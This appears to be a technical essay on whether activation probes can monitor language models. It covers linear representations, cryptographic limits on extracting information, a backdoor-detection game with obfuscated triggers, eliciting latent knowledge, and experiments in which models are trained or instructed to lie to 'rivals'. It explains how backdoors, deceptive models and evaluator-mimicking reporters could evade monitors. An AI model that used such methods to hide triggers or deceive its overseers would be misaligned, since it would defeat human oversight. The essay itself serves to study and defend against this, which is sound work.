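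A linear probe can sometimes read a curved representation. If the days of the week lie in a circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the others unless the activations contain more than the circle. No single counterexample could refute the weak hypothesis, so Lee and colleagues want anyone claiming linearity to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the feature is merely readable or the model also uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

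Even a feature that has its own direction may be hard to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, model the activations as a sum in which each feature zᵢ contributes its value times a vector aᵢ. A linear probe b for feature i then gives

b·A = zᵢ(b·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(b·aⱼ) over all other features j

The last part is interference, which arises when a model has far more features than dimensions. A probe then can't be perpendicular to all the other features' vectors, so every active feature may disturb the reading. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them all with a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k), but a linear decoder needs a number that grows roughly as k². A linear probe might therefore work on prompts that activate few features and fail on those that activate many. If k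 stays fixed, though, the number of features that linear probes can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Success with a linear probe has its own ambiguity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed two hidden numbers through fixed random functions and then through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 units per layer, a linear probe recovered the hidden numbers almost perfectly. The xor example shows how this can happen. One extra unit, max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1), is 1 only when both activations are 1, and

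Z = A₁ + A₂ − 2·max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1)

so a linear probe that also sees this unit can read Z exactly, even though nothing trained the unit to detect lies.

To tell the cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variation in the activations the hidden numbers explained. At 1,024 units, they explained about 20% in the random network and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights to output the numbers. Six pretrained vision models had more structure than a random network but much less than a fully linear one. These figures may not carry over to language models, but a developer can make a similar check by training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the language model.

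When a linear probe fails, the developer may also have trained it to predict the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, which looked like evidence of a non-linear representation. When researchers instead trained probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. A piece's colour is the xor of whose piece it is and whose turn it is. The researchers found a linear variable by changing the labels, without changing the model or using a more powerful probe.

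## Information that is present but infeasible to extract

A more flexible probe helps only if some practical computation can recover the variable. Even if the activations determine Z exactly, so that TV is 1 and the ceiling is 100%, every method of computing Z might take too long to be practical.

Computer scientists usually call a computation efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the number of steps is the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the steps by eight, whereas if it is 2 to the power of the length, each extra bit doubles them. Because the distinction is about growth, it doesn't apply to a single network of fixed size, but it does identify problems that soon become infeasible as they get larger.

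### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use a standard example from cryptography. Choose a prime number p and a suitable base g, raise g to a secret power x, and keep only the remainder after dividing by p:

y = gˣ mod p

With p = 23, g = 5 and x = 6, g^x is 15,625, and dividing it by p leaves a remainder y of 8. Each x from 1 to 22 gives a different remainder, so 8 determines x completely. Finding x is easy here because there are only 22 possibilities. If p has 2,048 bits, computing y from x still takes at most about 4,100 multiplications, but trying every x could take around 2^2,048 steps. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

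Suppose a layer's activations contain p, g and y, and nothing else about x. These values determine x, but a probe that extracted it would have to solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. Some facts about x are still easy to extract. Raising y to the power (p − 1)/2 and dividing by p leaves a remainder of 1 if x is even and p − 1 if it is odd. For y = 8 the remainder is 1, so x is even. A claim of infeasibility therefore has to specify the variable, because some facts can be easy to extract from the same activations when others are not. Marshall and Kirchner add that a network could instead encrypt its input with a scheme that protects every bit.

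Such claims also depend on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. The evidence for one-way functions is that many people have tried and failed to reverse the leading candidates.

Marshall and Kirchner expect something similar in a neural network for reasons of efficiency. They treat a layer's activations as a code with limited space, so the best code keeps only what the task requires. If the task is to output y, an optimal code at the last layer contains y and no other trace of x, so no efficient decoder can recover x. They claim only that such a case exists, and don't show that training on ordinary tasks leads to one.

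The argument also depends on which parts of the network the monitor reads. The network received x as an input, so a monitor that also reads the first layer could find x there. The argument further requires the code to be close to optimal, and Marshall and Kirchner's own measurements suggest that real codes are not. They found a partly redundant code in a network trained to reconstruct images, and adding noise during training made it more redundant. A redundant code can leave extra traces of the input for a probe to find.

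Even in the optimal case, the model's later layers have the same difficulty as the monitor, because they are also an efficient computation. They can't recover x from y unless their weights contain a secret key that makes decoding easy. Without a key, x can influence later behaviour only through facts that are easy to compute from y. If the weights do contain a key, a monitor that reads only the activations could fail, but one that also has the weights might find the key and use it. Whether the key can be hidden from a monitor that has all the weights is a harder question.

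### A game about altered inputs

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied it with a game between an attacker and a detector. The attacker plants a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently on a particular input called the trigger. The latent variable is whether the present input is the trigger. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game has four steps:

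1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with the trigger. The detector has to say which.

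The detector receives only one of the two functions. It has a complete description of that function, equivalent to a model's weights, and can run it on other inputs. Its confidence is the share of games it is guaranteed to win against any attacker, including one who knows its method. Because the two cases are equally likely, this share is also the minimum balanced accuracy it is guaranteed.

The game gives the detector an input to judge because detection can be infeasible without one. Christiano and colleagues cite Goldwasser and others, who showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone can find.

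The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. In the class of functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all the rest, an attacker who knew the trigger x\* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on x\* and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the detector was given f or f\*, it would receive a function with its single 1 at a random place, together with an unrelated random input. The two distributions would be identical, so no detector could win more than half the games.

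### Detectors with unlimited time

Without limits on computation, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The class above has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions can answer 1 on two inputs at once. If the VC dimension is d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

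1 − Θ(d·ε)

or ½ if that is larger. The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". Their proof gives the constants, and puts the best detector's failure rate between (d − 1)ε/2 and 15dε. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the product dε is 0.1%, and the failure rate is between 0.05% and 1.5%.

The lower figure comes from a simple attack. The attacker finds 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, gives 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The labels of the 999 rare inputs are random, so flipping one produces an equally plausible labelling. A detector receives a rare input in about 0.1% of games, and then it can only guess and is wrong half the time.

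To reach the upper figure, the detector runs the function it was given on 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict the original function's answer on the suspect input. If the given function's answer differs from the prediction, that is evidence of tampering. The altered function differs from the original on at most one input in a million, so the sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer. The detector repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote, which makes that source of error negligible. The remaining error comes from predictions that are wrong even with samples that contain no altered answers.

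Christiano and colleagues describe the altered function as "strange" compared with its neighbours, and the detector as sampling a more normal function close to it. They also analyse a second method, which randomly picks a function that mostly agrees with the suspect one and compares their outputs on the input. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, but they think it could take less computation to approximate and might detect oddities already in the original function.

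### Detectors with limited time

The prediction step above takes exponential time, so it doesn't show what a usable monitor could do. Learning can make the step efficient for some classes of functions. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can use random labelled examples of any function in it to find a rule that is probably right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the detector can use such an algorithm to make its predictions, so every efficiently learnable class has an efficient detector.

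The reverse is false, because a detector can succeed on functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. They construct a class of such functions, whose answers look like independent coin tosses. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker can't find an f\* that is close enough to f, and the detector can always answer "unaltered". They then extend the class so that a function's answer can be overridden on a single input, with the override written into the function's description. An attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the detector only has to check whether the suspect input is the overridden one. They call this example somewhat contrived.

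Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient detector can do noticeably better than chance on general circuits if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits of polynomial size can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a given length, including that of a neural network. Indistinguishability obfuscation means that an efficient program can rewrite circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of any two equal-sized circuits with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have built such a program from well-studied assumptions, but those assumptions are unproven, as is the existence of one-way functions.

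In the attack behind this theorem, f\* differs from f on only one input, so a detector with unlimited time would almost always win. For example, if a circuit's description is a million bits long, the VC dimension is at most a million. With 100-bit inputs, ε is 2^−100, and the unlimited detector fails at most about once in 10^23 games. The description and the input determine the answer almost perfectly, but for large enough circuits an efficient detector does essentially no better than chance. This is the clearest known case of a safety-relevant variable that is present but infeasible to extract.

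The theorem covers detectors that have everything except the attacker's secrets. Christiano and colleagues note that the secret key used to build the function would make detection easy, just as a key makes an encrypted message easy to read. They leave open whether an efficient detector exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, where depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Haralambiev notes that a transformer without a chain of thought is limited to circuits of constant depth, so the theorem for general circuits may not apply to a single pass through a language model. With a long enough chain of thought, a model can perform any polynomial-time computation.

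### A detector that reads structure

A decision tree checks one bit of its input at a time. The result of each check determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer, 0 or 1. For small trees and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a detector that needs no examples. It follows the suspect input's path through the tree and flags the input if the leaf is too deep.

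Each check halves the share of inputs that remain on the path, so a random input reaches a particular leaf at depth D with probability 2^−D. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 1,000 that are 20 or more checks deep. The probability that a random input reaches any of them is at most

1,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.095%

so a detector that flags depths of 20 or more raises a false alarm less than once in 1,000 inputs.

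The detector also catches nearly every trigger, because a change that affects few inputs has to be deep in the tree. Suppose the trigger reaches depth D in the original tree and depth D\* in the altered one. The two paths together check at most D + D\* bits. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so its answer changes too. These inputs make up at least 2^−(D + D\*) of the total, which can't exceed ε. If ε is below one in a trillion, D + D\* must be at least 40. The attacker chooses the original tree without knowing the trigger, which is a random input, so D is under 20 in more than 99.9% of games. In those games D\* is above 20, so the detector raises the alarm.

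This detector runs the decision tree once, on the suspect input, and finds a backdoor if the tree needed an unusually specific path to produce its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such a method mechanistic. Learning-based detectors instead run the function on many other inputs to learn how it usually behaves, and find a backdoor when the answer is unexpected. The mechanistic detector is also much faster than any algorithm that could learn the tree.

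Reading structure gets harder when the same function can be written in many ways. A detector can miss a change to a circuit if it only looks for gates that receive a combination of inputs they would almost never receive on random data. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to Thomas Read. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two bits are both 1. The altered formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two disagree on a single input. Written plainly, the altered formula has a part that checks for this run of 1s, and with 41 bits that part is active on only one random input in a trillion. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the detector finds nothing unusual. It would have to rewrite the formula first, and general obfuscation is designed to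 defeat such rewriting.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy fails for the random trigger, because a deceptive model's triggers would arise from its architecture and training data instead of a random draw. A detector that relearns the model's behaviour might therefore relearn the deception too. They expect mechanistic detectors to transfer better, because finding the computation the model uses to detect training wouldn't depend on how the trigger arose. The decision tree detector is one of very few mechanistic examples they have.

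### Pseudorandom triggers and open activations

Haralambiev claims a stronger limit, that no efficient probe can detect a model whose harmful behaviour has a pseudorandom trigger. A pseudorandom function F_k depends on a secret key k, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. If a model misbehaves on an input x whenever the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, half of all inputs are triggers, with no pattern that someone without the key could find.

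The theorem about predicting triggers from inputs is sound. Suppose an efficient algorithm could study labelled examples and then predict triggers among new inputs with 60% accuracy. Anyone could use it to test whether an unknown function was the pseudorandom function F_k or truly random, because its accuracy on a random function would be 50%. No efficient test can tell a pseudorandom function from a random one, so the algorithm can't exist.

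He then extends the result to probes. He argues that since the model computes its activations efficiently from the input, a probe of the activations is just another efficient algorithm applied to the input. But computing the activations also requires the weights, which contain the key. The theorem assumes an outsider who doesn't have the key, while a monitor that reads activations has access to the results of a computation that used it.

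The simplest network of this kind is a counterexample. It computes F_k(x), stores the first bit in one unit, and uses that unit to choose between good and bad behaviour. A linear probe with a coefficient of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others detects every trigger, and the pseudorandom function remains secure. About 30 labelled runs would be enough to find the unit. If the activations are 5,376 numbers, as in Gemma 3 27B, and the other units are unrelated to the trigger, the chance that any of them matches 30 random labels is about one in 200,000.

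This also answers Haralambiev's argument against non-linear probes. He says that a flexible probe could represent a pseudorandom function but couldn't learn it from a feasible number of examples. That is correct if the probe has to compute the function from the input, but the probe doesn't have to learn the function if the model has already computed it.

In a note to his formal definitions, Haralambiev acknowledges that his proof gives the observer only black-box access to F_k. He says that extending it to an observer with the weights would require indistinguishability obfuscation, and he leaves that step as a conjecture. But even a perfectly obfuscated network must produce an output, which in his construction is aligned behaviour on some inputs and misaligned behaviour on the rest. If an efficient observer can tell these behaviours apart, it needs only to read the output. By the causal-use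 argument, the activations must then be readable too, because the rest of the network can serve as the decoder.

Obfuscation could hide the trigger only if the observer couldn't judge the output. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the detector sees the altered answer but doesn't know what the original would have been. Subtly bad advice could be similarly hard to judge.

### Whether ordinary training produces hardness

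All of these hard cases require a designer. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. They think a trained network could much more plausibly be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer such networks. But a developer also has the training data and a record of the training process, which may be enough to find a trigger despite the obfuscation.

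Haralambiev disagrees about what training tends to produce. He argues that rewarding a model for coherent justifications pushes it towards complex beliefs, and that a long chain of thought gives it enough computation to approach cryptographic hardness. His own experiment doesn't test this, because its trigger was a question about losing weight, which anyone can recognise from the prompt. He lists the real complexity of such triggers as an open question.

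His theorem also gives a reason to doubt that this kind of hardness would arise by accident. Training is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, so if no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom trigger from labelled inputs, training can't either. A network could still acquire a trigger that its data didn't specify, perhaps from its random initial weights, but nothing in the data would lead training to preserve the exact function. A person who knows the key can write such a trigger directly into the weights, which makes sabotage a more plausible source.

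A problem that is hard in theory can also become easier when the observer needs less. Finding a circuit inside a neural network, a minimal set of components that explains a behaviour, is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the difficulty comes from requiring a minimal set. Its method needs only a list of components that the network can lose one at a time without changing its behaviour, and existing scoring methods find these quickly. A monitor may similarly need only one bit from the activations, not a full account of how the model computed it.

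### The no-coincidence conjecture

A more general question is whether networks with surprising properties always have an identifiable structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits have 3n-bit inputs and outputs. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

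This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. Each has about a one in a million chance of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. If the outputs were independent, the probability of having none would be roughly 10^−455,000. There are 10^60,000 circuits with 10,000 gates and a million options for each gate, which is still far too few for us to expect even one to have P by chance.

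According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and a short advice string, and has these two properties:

- For every circuit with P, some advice string makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

The advice string explains the coincidence. If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, it would need a full proof each time. But it may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, so an accepted string doesn't have to prove that P holds. Hilton, one of the researchers behind the backdoor game, points out that the string only has to reveal some structure that could cause P. For example, the verifier could begin by accepting any circuit whose mix of gates is too unusual to be random.

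Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) explain in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that the conjecture, if true, is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, so interpreting a network is feasible. If it is false, they write, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect some inside AI models.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, not that a monitor can find it. Suppose an attacker builds a circuit that obviously has P and then obfuscates it. The advice string could be a record of each step, which the verifier checks by repeating the steps. Someone without the record might never find it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses a technology that would describe a model's algorithms during training, which could remove the need to search for an explanation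 afterwards. It depends on several other components that don't exist yet.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman, who works at the centre, reports that small circuits generated to have P showed obvious structure, but structure is hard to hide in a small circuit. Hilton says that an earlier version of the principle, about counting triangles, turned out to be true for a relatively uninteresting reason, because the setting wasn't rich enough. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture more useful if true, and gives sceptics more ways to refute it.

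### Wide random networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted a version of the conjecture for neural networks, so they needed networks that behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They showed that very wide networks with random weights behave this way exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard Gaussian input. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, does not, because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting that average makes it meet the condition.

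The reason is that each layer changes the correlation between two inputs. If the correlation starts at 0.5, two layers of ReLU raise it to 0.61 and then 0.68, and in a deep network it approaches 1. The shifted ReLU lowers it to 0.43 and then 0.36, and in a deep network it approaches 0. Plain ReLU networks therefore tend to give similar outputs for different inputs, which already gives them a structure that random functions lack.

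Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. A network has the property if no input made up of 1s and −1s gives an all-negative output. As written, this property doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network would have one all-negative output on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none, and no verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would fix this. With n = 40, about a million inputs would then meet the requirement on average, as in the circuit example.

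The networks also approximate random functions less closely than reversible circuits do. For circuits of polynomial size, the remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small, while a neural network may need exponential width to make it that small. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. Neither the circuit version nor a repaired neural version appears to have been settled by October 2026. Both are about random networks, and a proof for those wouldn't automatically apply to a trained model.

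## How labels determine which variable a probe reads

A probe can miss a variable that is present in the activations and easy to compute. The developer shows the probe what to look for only through labelled examples, and those examples may fit more than one variable. Suppose a developer collects true and false statements by instructing a model to be honest or to lie, and the model always obeys. The probe could learn to detect false statements or to detect instructions to lie:

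| What the model does | In the training data? | The statement is false | The instruction asked for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction to be honest | Yes | No | No |
| Obeys an instruction to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disobeys an instruction to lie | No | No | Yes |
| Lies without any instruction to | No | Yes | No |

The last two columns match in both training rows. They differ in the bottom row, which is the case the developer wants to catch.

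### Aliasing

Two variables Z₁ and Z₂ are aliased on a training set if Z₁(x) = Z₂(x) for every run x in it. A training procedure then receives the same activations with the same labels whichever variable the developer has in mind, so it returns the same probe. On new runs where the two variables differ, each verdict is right about one and wrong about the other, so

accuracy for Z₁ + accuracy for Z₂ = 100%

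The bound based on total variation distance (TV) applies here too, if we treat the developer's intention as the hidden variable and the training data as the observation. Suppose a coin toss decides which variable the developer means. The data are the same either way, so TV is 0, and no procedure using only these data can identify the intended variable more than half the time.

Richer activations don't fix aliasing, because they may make both variables easier to read. A larger probe doesn't either, because it can fit even more functions to the same labels. Aliasing is therefore a limit in principle only for a given set of labels. A developer with different labels may be able to read the intended variable from the same activations.

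More examples help only if some of them separate the variables. If Z₁ and Z₂ differ on a share δ of cases, n independent examples include at least one such case with probability

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With 2,000 examples and a δ of one in 1,000, the probability is 86%, though the training procedure may treat one or two exceptions as noise. If δ is 0, the probability is 0 for any n.

The labels must also record the right variable in examples where the two variables differ. In roughly 15 to 20% of Kumar's examples, the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. Kumar labelled the examples by instruction, which may be why the probe flagged these true answers as readily as real lies.

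### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is harder when the model has information that the people labelling its data lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to encode the tampering in its activations. A second network, the reporter, therefore reads those activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and a probe is a very simple reporter.

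People train the reporter on cases they can judge with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter fit their labels perfectly:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's own picture of the vault into an answer.
- A **human simulator** takes the plan and the predicted video, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

They give different answers when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when the developer most needs the reporter. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

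Adding cases that people find easy to judge can't separate the two, so Christiano and colleagues consider ways to label harder ones. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that other people would miss, and label the results. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for every trick a human operator might use.

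AI assistants could then teach the operator more about the world, so that the operator could label still harder cases. But the predictor may have learned something that even these assistants can't explain with reasonable effort. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human would fit all the new labels and still miss tampering that relies on what the assistants couldn't explain. People could try adopting the predictor's model of the world, but it might have no concept corresponding to "diamond", and then they could use it to label only the video.

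### Choosing between reporters that fit the labels

Since both reporters fit the labels, a developer might try to favour the direct translator with an extra rule, for example by preferring simpler reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to convert the predictor's concepts into human ones. However, that conversion may get more complex as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, preferring simpler reporters could favour the simulator.

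Preferring faster reporters has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, but simulating a person may be faster if the training cases are easy to reason about. Christiano and colleagues think this approach is more promising, because a carefully chosen dataset might make the simulation too slow.

A third rule checks for consistency across cases. Two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that a person would notice the tampering in only one of them. It would be suspicious if the reporter described tampering only in that one. But a reporter could learn to give whatever set of answers passes the checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also say their argument against consistency checks is far from conclusive.

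The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 more proposals from a public contest. One was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might cover the camera with a fake picture of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until the camera no longer records the switch. Between the last two attempts, the human simulator's answer changes suddenly, while the direct translator's answer stays similar. The proposal fails if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because inserting "not" would then be a small change to the activations but a large change to the world they describe.

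The truth sometimes varies even when the video stays the same, so another proposal rewarded reporters whose answers also vary. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary probes on models trained to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually tracked the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. Simple probes could also recover correct answers to problems harder than those in their training data. This is encouraging, though the researchers could score the probes only on problems whose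 answers they knew.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee honesty. In their example, an engineer trains an AI to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say, so it will call code correct when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem assumes that the training procedure doesn't favour some of the AIs that perform optimally in training over others. Rules that favour simplicity or consistency are attempts to change that. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, the result is stronger, and every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

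*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on a range of evaluation standards, from weak to strong, in the hope of eliciting what it knows about an ideal evaluator. But if no label comes from an ideal evaluator, the result still depends on how the model extrapolates from the labels of weaker evaluators.

### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied aliasing in a game simple enough that every candidate variable can be labeled. Each prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. Under the rules, the model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit. The model replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit.

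With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A probe trained only on allies could therefore be reading either one. With rivals they are opposites, so the same probe's scores must satisfy

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

One of the models was Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards for honesty to allies and lies to rivals. It lied to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies to read the true bit averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A developer might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. But a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. Other models gave these results, again at the final layer and on rivals:

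| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained with rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

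The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. In these models, the probes trained on allies mostly tracked the truth. The labels were consistent with both readings, and which one the probes followed varied by model.

Testing on more allies would not have revealed the difference. Jayabahu also gave Llama 3.1 8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared two probes, the first trained on allies under that wording and the second on allies under another. Both were 100% accurate on allies held back from training, but on the same rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

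The successful probe's training data included labelled rivals and about twice as many examples (700 instead of 350). Jayabahu did not compare the two methods with equal amounts of data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Doubling the number of allies would have left the labels ambiguous, though it might have changed which variable the probe happened to follow.

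The most important caveat is that the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. That would show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not that the model has a belief about it. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model trained with rewards, at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers became truthful. The model may therefore make little use of what the probe reads, although this was a limited test.

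In a second version of the game, the model had to infer the bit. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma 2 9B, then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe in the second version was reading something the model had computed. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a model that consistently lies about something it has worked out.

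The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

### How many labels it takes

A few well-chosen examples may be enough to single out the right variable. Suppose 1,000 candidate variables fit the existing labels, and each new example rules out a random half of the wrong ones. After ten examples, about one wrong candidate remains on average. After twenty, the chance that any remains is about one in 1,000. The developer still needs enough data to fit the probe's coefficients, but ordinary examples can supply much of that data.

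Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether plentiful negatives can make up for a shortage of positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails in Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B. One set of probes had equal numbers of positives and negatives. The other had the same positives but a large fixed number of negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They repeated each test with ten random orderings of the data and scored the probes on balanced test sets. These are the average gains from using the larger number of negatives, for the five best kinds of probe:

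| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in share caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The extra negatives improved AUROC mainly when positives were scarce. The benefit didn't fully carry over to spam sent as text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 there, but the share of spam caught fell by 3.1 percentage points.

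Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write extra spam examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples, but increasing them tenfold or more made the probes worse. They suggest that the probes had started learning the style of the generated text. This is aliasing again, because every added example is both spam and written by GPT-4o-mini.

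Their honesty labels show that even a careful dataset can fail to separate two variables. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral conditions, so that ignorance wouldn't count as dishonesty. But if the model knows the right answer to every question, its answer is false exactly when it contradicts what the model believes. A probe trained on these examples could be reading either whether the answer is false or whether it contradicts the model's belief. To separate the two, the developer would need cases in which the model sincerely gives a wrong answer.

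Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misalignment. Some models may also produce too few positive examples even for this method. *AgentDecept* put AI agents under pressure, and its AI judge found deception in 7 of 405 runs by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 runs by Claude Opus 5.

### Probing another model's transcripts

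The falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, with its AUROC of 0.979, judged transcripts of Gemini agents from the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM computes its activations from the transcript alone. If H is Gemini's hidden state, T the transcript and A GLM's activations, the data-processing inequality therefore gives

I(H; A) ≤ I(H; T)

Suppose Gemini writes the same transcript twice, once after noticing that a step failed and once without noticing. GLM's activations when it reads the transcript are the same both times, so no probe of them can distinguish the two cases. Any probe of them must be reading evidence in the text, such as an error message followed by a claim of success.

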